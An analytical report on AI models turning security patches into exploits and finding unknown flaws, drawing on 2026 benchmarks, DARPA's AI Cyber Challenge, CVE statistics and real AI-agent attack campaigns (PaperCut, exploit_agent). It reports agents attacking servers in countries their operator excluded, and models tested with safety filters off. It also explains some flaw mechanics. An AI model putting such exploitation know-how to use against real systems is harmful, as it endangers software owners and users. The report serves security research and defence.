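Anthropic chose the flaws and designed the grading. It also sells access to its models, and a frightening result helps advertise them. The summary goes further than the data in at least one place, where it says that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. In the experiments, the best model exploited fewer than half the flaws in each set, and the Firefox exploits alone took about 12 hours.

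The models also ran with their safeguards off. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by university researchers and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal safety filters switched back on. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped the model before it used any tools, and in the rest the model made no progress towards an exploit.

### Tests by other researchers

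Other groups have measured the same steps on different software, and their results mostly agree with Anthropic's.

| Study | Software | Starting material | Best model | Triggered | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Source patch | Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Windows kernel | Compiled patch, advisory | Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
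| Lee and Brumley | Chrome's JavaScript engine | Source patch, description | Mythos Preview | 37 of 41 | 18 of 41 |
| Wang and colleagues | Open-source programs, Chrome's engine, Linux kernel | Triggering input, description | Mythos Preview | Supplied | 157 of 898 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | 53 open-source projects | Compiled patch | GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Lee and Brumley's study is the closest check on the Firefox result. Brumley also led the 2008 work. They tested Chrome's engine with its normal defences switched on, and automatic tests, rather than a language model, decided whether each attempt succeeded. Mythos Preview managed to run its own code by exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws. It had three runs per flaw at an average of $204 each, so each exploited flaw cost about $1,400 including the failures, a little less than in the Windows experiment. In one case the model completed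 a route that Lee and another expert had dismissed as too complex to carry out reliably.

None of the eight publicly available models in that study ran its own code on any flaw in the main test. GPT-5.5 did so once when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's own programming tool. According to The Decoder, a later leaderboard gave somewhat higher counts of 21 flaws for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5. LLM Stats lists a score of 0.78 on this benchmark for the newer Claude Fable 5, which is higher than Mythos Preview's result whether one counts flaws fully exploited or the average share of the 16 capabilities.

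#### Triggering is cheap

By early 2026, a model could often trigger even Linux kernel flaws, which researchers had considered particularly difficult for language models. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patches for 100 kernel flaws that people had already shown to be exploitable. It triggered 56 on the first run and 64 after repeated runs. The average attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4. Pu and colleagues did not ask the model for exploits, so their result covers only the first three stages.

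GPT-5.6 did even better in November, when Wijayadi and colleagues gave it compiled programs and no descriptions of the flaws. It triggered 88 of 100 flaws, while Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and Kimi K3 triggered 64. GPT-5.6 produced an exploit in only 20 attempts, Opus 5 in six and Kimi K3 in none. GPT-5.6 averaged a little over two hours and $28 per flaw.

For most of these models, gaining control is now harder than understanding the patch. This differs from 2008, when human experts found that reaching the flawed code was the hardest part.

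#### How much the patch and the reasoning help

Wijayadi and colleagues also tested how much the patch helps. They ran GPT-5.6 on 20 flaws with and without the patched version. With it, the model triggered 18 flaws instead of 11 and exploited five instead of two. The average cost fell from about $37 to $31. The increase from two exploits to five could easily be luck, but the improvement in triggering is less likely to be. The patched program helped the model find the flaw and let it check that an input crashed only the old version.

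In four of the model's successful attempts, the patched flaw seemed too weak to give it control, so it found another in the same old version of the program. Wang and colleagues saw a model use a different flaw more often. Mythos Preview broke into 226 of their 898 targets, but they did not count 69 of these as successes because it had used a flaw other than the one it was supposed to exploit.

More reasoning greatly improved the results. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 triggered six of the same 20 flaws and exploited none when given the patch. With the maximum amount, it triggered 18 and exploited five, and the average cost rose from about $2 to $31. Some of the failures without extended reasoning came from mishandled tools, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking harder about the flaw. Extra attempts also helped, raising the share of flaws exploited from about 12% in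 a single run to 25% in the best of three.

#### Defences still stop most exploits

The standard protections greatly reduce these scores. Wang and colleagues first ran their benchmark with several defences off, then repeated the successful cases with them on. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits fell to 45, and GPT-5.5's 120 fell to 21. After Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt their test programs with common protections, GPT-5.6 could repeat only two of its 20 exploits. Bad luck and technical failures explain part of this second drop, since the model also failed to trigger five of the flaws it had triggered before.

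These defences do not always stop an attacker. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws in Chrome's engine with all the defences enabled. However, its exploits only had to work on one known version in a laboratory. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work on an unknown version, evade security software or stay on the machine afterwards.

The researchers above all ran the models' exploits to see whether they worked. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models that drafted exploits from public records, but used a language model to grade the drafts. The scores are useful for comparing the quality of the writing, but are weak evidence of how many of the exploits would work.

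### How long the same work took people

Xiao and colleagues compare their results with three examples from before AI could do this work. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through unpatched Windows computers 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in remote-access equipment, appeared after about two weeks. They write that 16 of the 25 n-days in Mandiant's 2020 analysis took a month or more to exploit.

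These intervals are poor measures of how long an expert needs to build an exploit from a patch. WannaCry used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built before the patch existed and that hackers leaked a month after the patch's release, so the 59 days include no time for studying the patch. Attackers were exploiting Citrix Bleed before Citrix fixed it.

The Mandiant figure appears to be the wrong way round. In Mandiant's data for 2018–19, attackers exploited 64% of the n-days within a month of the patch, which would mean 16 of the 25 took less than a month and nine took longer. The dates are also those of the first known attacks, so the exploits may have been ready earlier.

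Errata Security's account is a better guide to what skilled people could do. In 2008 the company expected that someone would probably have a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch for a major new flaw. Less urgent work took longer. The private group that RAND studied needed up to a month for most of its exploits, although it had found most of the flaws itself.

One hour for an exploit of Firefox's engine is a big improvement on that 24-hour estimate, but the larger change is in how many patches an attacker can afford to study. Few experts could do this work, and a difficult exploit might take one of them days, so they kept to the flaws that looked most valuable. At $4 to trigger a Linux flaw and about $2,000 for a full Windows exploit, an attacker can try every patch in a monthly release and see which ones lead to a working exploit. None of these studies timed human experts on the same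 patches, so nobody yet knows exactly how much time is saved on each flaw.

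## Finding unknown flaws with AI

Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no patch to study, and a large program can have millions of lines of code. This difficulty limited both how many zero-days attackers had and how many flaws owners could fix before anyone exploited them.

### How an automated search works

Experts have long used two kinds of tool to find unknown flaws. Static analysis tools examine code without running it and flag patterns that often cause flaws. They can cover a whole program but raise many false alarms, which someone has to check. Fuzzing tools run the program on millions of partly random inputs and watch for crashes. Most of them keep any input that reaches new code and vary it further. A crash is strong evidence of a flaw, but random changes rarely produce an input that meets strict conditions, such as a correctly compressed file.

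A language model can look for flaws by reading code and writing inputs to test whether a possible flaw is real. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. The model first ranks every file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles data from the internet may get a 5. Many copies of the model then work separately, each on one file and on a computer cut off from the internet, with little more instruction than to find a vulnerability. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to test for flaws, and reports either a flaw with an input that triggers it or no flaw. Another copy then judges whether each reported flaw is real and important.

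False reports of memory errors are easy to filter out by running the program on the input that supposedly triggers the error. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when it touches memory it shouldn't, which confirms the error independently of the model. Carlini and colleagues write that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported 112 flaws in Firefox, all of them genuine. Mistakes in login rules are harder to confirm because they don't cause a memory error that the tool can detect.

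Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services use. FFmpeg divides each frame of video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Entries in the table go up to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses that highest value to mean "no slice". But nothing limits the number of slices in a frame. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is number 65,535. While decoding that slice, FFmpeg looks up a neighbouring block that doesn't exist, finds 65,535 in the table, and treats the block as part of the same slice. It then writes outside the memory it had set aside.

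Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so a fuzzer that randomly changes ordinary files is very unlikely to produce a frame with 65,536. Someone reading the code only has to notice that the two numbers can match, though many people had read it without noticing. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The crash required a number to be both below a certain value and above a larger one, which should be impossible. But OpenBSD compared numbers by subtracting them and checking the sign of the result, and a number about 2³¹ away passed both tests because the subtraction wrapped around. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. The whole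 search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

### DARPA's two challenges

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has run two contests for systems that search for flaws without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, the systems found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs on a specially built platform. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes that contest as a proof of concept that relied on techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, which uses formulas to work out which inputs reach a given piece of code.

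The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) followed in 2023–2025, with the health research agency ARPA-H as a partner. The organisers planted realistic new flaws in real open-source programs, so that no model could have memorised the answers. The systems had to find and patch the flaws but not exploit them. Programme manager Andrew Carney explains in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that many people were already working on automated discovery, whereas automated patching was the gap.

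For the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers used five programs, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. The seven best teams each won $2 million and a place in the final, according to DARPA (2024).

#### The rules of the final

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), is the fullest account of the final. Some of them competed, including members of the winning team. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and its system had to run for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers set 53 challenges, of which 48 counted towards the score. The system had to search a whole program in some challenges and find a flaw in a recent code change in others.

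Systems could earn up to 6 points for a patch, up to 2 for an input that triggered a flaw, and up to 1 for judging whether a static analysis warning was valid. They could also earn up to 7 points for correctly grouping their submissions about the same flaw, or lose 7 for grouping them wrongly. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

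| Team | Score | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | Many independent search methods and eight patching agents |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Fixed procedures, with models only where older tools fall short |
| Theori | 210.7 | Model-driven agents that start from suspected flaws |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23 model-based strategies, in mostly AI-written code |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | The widest range of techniques, in 53 components |
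| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | Mainly fuzzing and program analysis |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | Fuzzing, with several models in parallel or as backups |

The top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps in score to systems breaking down, so the scores are a poor guide to which approach finds flaws best. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory early on. Trail of Bits and Theori stalled after the compiled files for a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, filled about a terabyte of disk. Despite stalling, Theori would have finished second without its penalty for wrong submissions.

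#### Results and their denominators

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Two sets of percentages have been published for the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. At the award ceremony, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, reported that teams found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or 54 and 43 out of 70. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68%, with a note that the organisers recounted the planted flaws and arrived at 63, though the numbers found and patched did not change. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it must be a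 share of all 63, since 43 of 54 would be 80%.

Teams also supplied patches for 11 of the 18 real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Every team found at least one real flaw. The real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones of what such systems can do, because nobody designed them for a contest.

A successful task cost about $152 on average, but a task could be a triggering input, a patch, a judgement on a warning, or a grouping, and seven teams were working on the same challenges, so this is not the cost of finding a new flaw. Carney put total spending at $359,000, which works out to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws found, planted and real. That total covers seven overlapping searches, which a single team would not have to pay for.

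Some patches that pass every automatic test are still wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general-purpose patching agents, and expert reviewers rejected 38% and 46% of the agents' patches that had passed. About 16% and 21% of the passing patches from the two highest-scoring teams were wrong.

The contest says little about attacks, because no team had to turn a triggering input into an exploit.

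#### What the models contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same flaws under laboratory conditions to see how much the language models had helped. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs usually need more structure. The finalists found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed.

Some of those 22 needed an input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet, and models could work out the format from the source code. Others needed an input that met a condition, such as correct URL encoding, that random changes to an input almost never satisfy. In 15 of the 22, the system received a recent code change as input, which indicated roughly where to look.

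Models struggled with inputs that required several steps of encryption, because small errors added up. There was also little evidence that they could filter out false alarms. The organisers sent out 13 static analysis warnings, of which eight were valid. Two systems that relied on a model's judgement classified ten and nine correctly, but calling every warning valid would have got eight right.

Fuzzing remained useful. All seven teams ran it, and six used models to write its starting inputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

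### From Big Sleep to Project Glasswing

Outside contests, Google's Big Sleep was one of the first AI agents to find unknown flaws in real software, starting in 2024. By October 2026, developers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws in its public tracker, according to Lbath and colleagues. They also report that by mid-2025, agents could find and confirm flaws without human help.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model had found thousands of severe flaws. One of the company's regular tests covers about 7,000 places where outside data enters open-source programs. With one try at each, Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while Opus 4.6 produced at most about 275. Because Mythos Preview can also write exploits, Anthropic at first offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

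About 50 partners used the model to search their own software. After a month, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them severe. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations.

Outsiders can check only part of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other companies' models, and criticizes Anthropic for asking for trust instead of releasing details. The 7,000-place test compares only Anthropic's own models, so it does not settle whether Mythos Preview is better than other companies' models.

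VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, with the 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, most of which have not yet been fixed. The comparison is fair for open-source software, but Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list never includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The 10,000 severe flaws may therefore be real even though few appear in public records.

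### What maintainers think of the reports

The quality of AI-written reports varies widely. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers confirmed about 5% of them at curl, a widely used data-transfer program, in 2025, and 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL. By October 2026, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was describing many high-quality reports, though he considered most of the flaws in them low or medium severity.

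The variation depends partly on who checks the reports before a maintainer sees them. Anthropic initially hired security professionals to review every report before sending it. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of a sample of 198 reports. According to Lbath and colleagues, outside firms confirmed that 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Mythos Preview were real.

In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which leaves more of the checking to the maintainers who sign up. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers received 34 reports from the service and had assessed 25 by early November. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. The 24% confirmation rate is far below 90.6%, but the two figures measure different things. A report can describe a real programming mistake that doesn't affect security. Curl is also one of the most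 closely examined programs in the world.

Filtering can remove most of a model's findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Counts of raw findings, including Anthropic's 37,966, are therefore a poor guide to how many flaws an owner will agree to fix.

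### More, older and more severe flaws

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 public CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

The share of records with a high or critical severity score rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in the period from July to October 2026. The increase remained when Lbath and colleagues compared the same issuers and the same types of flaw. Comparing the same issuers matters because some organisations give higher scores than others, so a change in who issues the records could also raise the share.

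In several groups of software, including Windows and the Linux kernel, severe flaws at least ten years old were also disclosed 6 to 11 times as often per month in July–October 2026 as in 2025. Much of the increase follows the growth in all records, but old flaws also made up a larger share of the flaws whose age is known. Outside the Linux kernel, only 2–3% of records are for flaws of known age, so the finding may not hold for most software.

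AI is an obvious explanation for the growth in vulnerability records in 2026, but its contribution is hard to measure because most records don't list the tool used to find the flaw. Records that credit an AI finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, when they made up 2.4–2.8% of all records each quarter. They account for only 4–5% of the year's growth, though the true share is probably much higher.

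Other details in the records suggest that new tools spread quickly. The number of people and organisations credited with finding a flaw rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to first-time finders, a share that had been falling since 2022. Cheap AI tools could explain this, but so could a rush of newcomers who had heard that flaws were now easy to find.

### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

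Most vulnerabilities are never attacked, and the same seems true of those found by AI. Garrity compiled 1,061 flaws found by AI by mid-2026 and found evidence that 14 of them, or 1.3%, had been exploited. The rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of the year was 1.4%, so he concludes that discovery by AI does not make a flaw more likely to be attacked.

The two rates are not quite comparable, because the 1.4% counts attacks on old flaws as well as new ones. The 200 or so new flaws that were attacked within 31 days made up about 0.6% of the half-year's CVE records. If most of the AI-found flaws are equally new, attackers may have used them about twice as often as other recent flaws. But the rate for AI-found flaws is based on only 14 cases, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. More cases may also emerge later.

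Garrity also argues that better models will probably help software makers more than attackers. A maker who finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone else knows about it, though the maker still has to get the fix installed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a tool has an 80% chance of finding each one. An attacker who searches first will find about 80. If the maker searches first and fixes 80, an attacker with the same tool will find about 16 of the remaining 20, or fewer if the tool tends to miss the same flaws every time.

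Vendors and projects seem to be searching their own code for flaws. The number of vulnerability records they issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while the number from third parties, such as independent researchers, rose 1.6-fold. Vendors have always had access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues take the larger rise as a sign that vendors have gained the most from AI so far.

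Software owners may have only a short head start over attackers. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, came out four months after Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's comparison it built browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview did. Owners who have not searched their code by then will be competing with attackers who have similar tools. If nobody maintains a piece of software, easier discovery helps only attackers, because nobody will fix the flaws.

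### Will the flaws run out?

If software contains few serious flaws, owners could find and fix nearly all of them, leaving few for attackers to find. If it contains a great many, each fix makes little difference. Schneier called these possibilities "sparse" and "plentiful" in 2014, after researchers had disagreed for years about which was true. According to Lbath and colleagues, Rescorla (2005) found no clear sign that mature software was running out of flaws, while Ozment and Schechter (2006) found that discoveries in OpenBSD declined after years of audits.

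The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 had been in the code throughout those audits. A falling discovery rate can therefore mean that people have found most of the flaws their current methods can detect, while others remain that better methods could find. A search with today's models could also leave flaws that only better methods would find.

Some practitioners expect the surge of 2026 to end once AI has searched the existing code. The number of records was still rising in October, and Lbath and colleagues see no sign that flaws are running out in the code they could date. But both sides would predict a rise at this stage, because even a small number of remaining flaws can produce many reports while people are still finding them. A better test would be to search the same program repeatedly with the same model, fixing the flaws each time, and see whether the number of new ones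 falls.

The overlap between separate searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws a program contains. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and have 50 in common, the program probably contains about 200 that such searches can find. If they have only two in common, the estimate is 5,000. Anthropic's public list showed two duplicates in September 2026 and more than 1,600 in November, an increase VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the flaws while they awaited a fix. But Anthropic updates the list in large batches, so the increase may only reflect when it recorded the duplicates. Similar models may also find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

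Programmers also keep adding flaws. *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (Catanzaro, 2026) argues that even experienced developers of GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, cannot write secure code in languages such as C and C++, where simple mistakes can have devastating consequences. The FFmpeg flaw began as a harmless oversight in 2003 and became a vulnerability only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. A later change can therefore make a thoroughly searched program vulnerable again.

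Writing code in programming languages that prevent memory errors reduces the number of new flaws. Lbath and colleagues consider this the best-supported defence they examined. In Android, memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, as developers wrote more of its new code in these languages.

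## From a working exploit to attacks on real targets

An attacker with an exploit that works on a test machine still has to find systems with the flaw, make the exploit work on the versions those systems run, deliver it, avoid detection and gain something from the access. Anthropic's study of patched flaws did not cover most of these steps. Some of them need reasoning, some depend on waiting or on access, and ordinary software automated others long before AI agents existed.

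### The steps after exploit writing

| Step | What it mostly depends on | Automation before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding exposed systems | Access to scanning data | Almost complete |
| Making the exploit reliable | Reasoning and testing | Little |
| Delivering the exploit | Access to the target | Complete for systems that anyone can reach online, partial for others |
| Avoiding detection | Reasoning and patience | Partial |
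| Profiting from access | Reasoning, then waiting for other people | Complete for simple schemes, little for extortion or spying |

Scanning services record which software responds at each internet address and let customers search the results. An attacker can therefore list thousands of likely targets in minutes, though the list won't include machines inside private networks.

Making an exploit reliable against real targets takes more work. In the laboratory tests, a model's exploit had to work on only one known version of the software. Real systems differ in version and settings, and attackers often can't see these differences in advance. They test the exploit on their own copies of the software and adjust it, and AI can speed up both steps.

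How an exploit reaches its target depends on the kind of flaw. A single request may be enough for a flaw in a web server, but an attacker with a browser exploit has to wait for someone to visit a malicious page. Better reasoning may produce a more convincing email, but it can't shorten the wait for the recipient to open it.

Once inside a network, an intruder who doesn't know what alarms it has may move slowly on purpose. The time needed to profit also varies. A coin miner, which uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency, begins mining immediately. Extortion takes longer because the intruder has to find data the victim would pay to protect, then wait for the victim to decide.

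### React2Shell, December 2025

React2Shell is a flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. It let an attacker run programs on a web server by sending one request, without logging in. All times in the table are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November | The researcher Lachlan Davidson reports the flaw to Meta |
| 3 December | Meta discloses the flaw and releases a fix; attempts to exploit it begin within hours |
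| 4 December, 21:30 | Rapid7 confirms that a working exploit is public |
| 5 December, 06:52 | An attacker installs a coin miner on a server in a case reported to Japan's JPCERT/CC |
| 5 December, 15:00 | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue |
| 7 December, 13:15 | A user's report alerts the server's owner to the break-in |

The dates come from The Record's *Chinese hackers exploiting React2Shell bug impacting countless websites, Amazon researchers say*, Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) and *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) by JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security incidents in Japan.

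Moses saw Chinese state-linked groups trying to use the flaw within hours, but many of the earliest attempts could not have succeeded because much of the exploit code then in circulation did not work. The Record quotes him on one attacker who tried 116 times in about an hour, apparently fixing the exploit by testing it on live targets. The break-in that JPCERT/CC dates to 5 December came about nine hours after Rapid7 confirmed a working exploit. The time-to-exploit would be a few hours if measured to the first attempts, or up to two days if measured to the first known success.

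Several attackers then used the same server. Over two days they installed more coin miners and several backdoors, programs that let an intruder return. JPCERT/CC also found suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses. The owner learned of the attacks only because one intruder had replaced the website with a notice in four languages urging people to install the patch.

Attacks and tests can look alike from outside. According to Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), most successful exploits came from red teams, security staff who attack their own organisation to test it. The real attackers mostly installed cryptocurrency miners. The internet company Cloudflare counted 582 million requests matching the exploit between 3 and 11 December, but some of the busiest tools labelled their requests as coming from security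 teams' scanners.

The attackers' methods were mostly familiar. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes attackers using ordinary vulnerability scanners, a standard program for testing websites, and commercial search services that let them narrow their target lists by region and type of organisation. It does not mention AI agents. By 8 December, attackers were also targeting Rapid7's decoys with the technique from the first working public exploit, to which they had attached their own programs. For a flaw this easy to use, AI could have saved attackers a day or two at most.

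### The PaperCut campaign, August 2026

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage their printers. On 27 August 2026, it published an advisory about two flaws that together let an outsider run programs on its print servers. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that attackers had already used both flaws as zero-days. Security researchers, including the firm Huntress, used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure.

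GreyNoise's *AI-Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* reconstructs a campaign that began four days after the advisory. GreyNoise describes one actor, probably Russian-speaking, which could be a person or a group. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the actor's addresses since early July for attacks on other companies' equipment, so the actor was not a beginner.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
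| 31 August, 14:44 | The actor sets up an empty workspace and downloads the old and new versions of PaperCut |
| 15:18 | The first list of possible targets is ready |
| 15:54 | AI agents compare the versions, develop exploits and try them on servers in Africa |
| 16:35 | The actor builds a laboratory network with a vulnerable server |
| 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia |
| 21:00 | The actor has full control of that target's network |
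| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign starts |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

Going from an empty workspace to the first break-in took 3 hours and 55 minutes. The agents were testing exploits after about 70 minutes, so most of the time went on building the attack tool, the target list and the laboratory. The actor had also searched for exploits that others had published, so the exploit may not have come entirely from comparing versions.

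The delays between steps lasted far longer than the steps themselves. Four days passed between the advisory and the empty workspace, and nearly 14 hours between the first break-in and the mass campaign. Once the campaign started, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise eventually counted 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

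The actor used hundreds of agents. They ran on Codex, OpenAI's program for letting a model use tools, but used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which examines project files recovered from the campaign, describes AI helping to manage the work as well as write the code. The files kept a record of finished tasks, obstacles and next steps from one session to the next. A person was still involved, and at one point the agents stopped to ask for permission to continue.

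Breaking into a server was much easier than taking over its network. The actor collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and deeper system secrets from 147, but gained full control of only 12 networks. The actor did not follow up every break-in, so 12 out of 440 should not be read as a 3% success rate. Gaining full control took between 5 and 144 minutes.

The agents also made mistakes. The actor had told them to avoid 28 countries, yet 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in those countries. In at least one case, Cloudflare's web firewall stopped the attack. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still helps against attackers who use AI.

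This campaign will barely affect statistics on time-to-exploit. Attackers had already used the flaws as zero-days, so the date of the first attack stays the same, and a catalogue of exploited flaws gains at most two entries even though the campaign had 395 victims.

### The framework on an exposed server

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a more automated system, which it named exploit_agent. Its analysts had found the system on a server that the operators left open to the internet. The system connects several AI agents to both commercial and downloaded language models. The agents watch popular web software for patches, compare the code before and after each one, draft an exploit and run it automatically. Comments in the system's code are in Russian, and the victims' data suggest that the operators are interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

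Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google believes no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. Two months earlier, Google had written that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

It is less clear how well the system worked. The stolen data show that some attacks succeeded, but the server also held password-guessing scripts, which may have supplied part of the data. Neither Otto nor Riley gives the number of victims, the share of exploits that worked or the time from patch to attack. Google adds that such systems are fast but leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

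Whether this was the first case without human involvement depends on how strictly that is defined. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign that the security company Palo Alto Networks had reported on 30 July. A Chinese-speaking operator sent one instruction over Telegram, and an agent running a DeepSeek model then chose a new target itself. SiliconANGLE reported another case in September, in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then left agents to scan for further targets, fix problems and change network addresses.

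Researchers could study the Telegram campaign because the agent had accidentally made its files public. Google also learned about exploit_agent from an exposed server. This evidence leaves out attackers who secure their machines, so some may be using better systems, and the known ones may be cruder than average.

### Models that anyone can download

On security benchmarks, open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months. Lbath and colleagues found that, within months, open-weight models could find and confirm flaws as autonomously as closed ones. In Anthropic's comparison, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built browser exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%.

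A company that runs a closed model can filter requests and suspend accounts, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Attackers don't always need a downloaded model, though: Moses describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls of one make in over 55 countries.

The PaperCut campaign suggests that many attacks don't need the best model either. PaperCut is a web application written in Java, so an exploit for it probably doesn't have to defeat the memory protections that stopped most of the models' exploits in laboratory tests. By the summer of 2026, open-weight models were good enough to exploit this kind of flaw.

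### Official warnings in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

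Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a breach report doesn't show how the intruder got in. One break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports.

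On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

These warnings don't contradict the flat catalogue figures, because those figures cover an earlier period and measure the number of flaws rather than attacks or victims.

### Why attackers use so few flaws

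More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers exploit remained near 1.4%.

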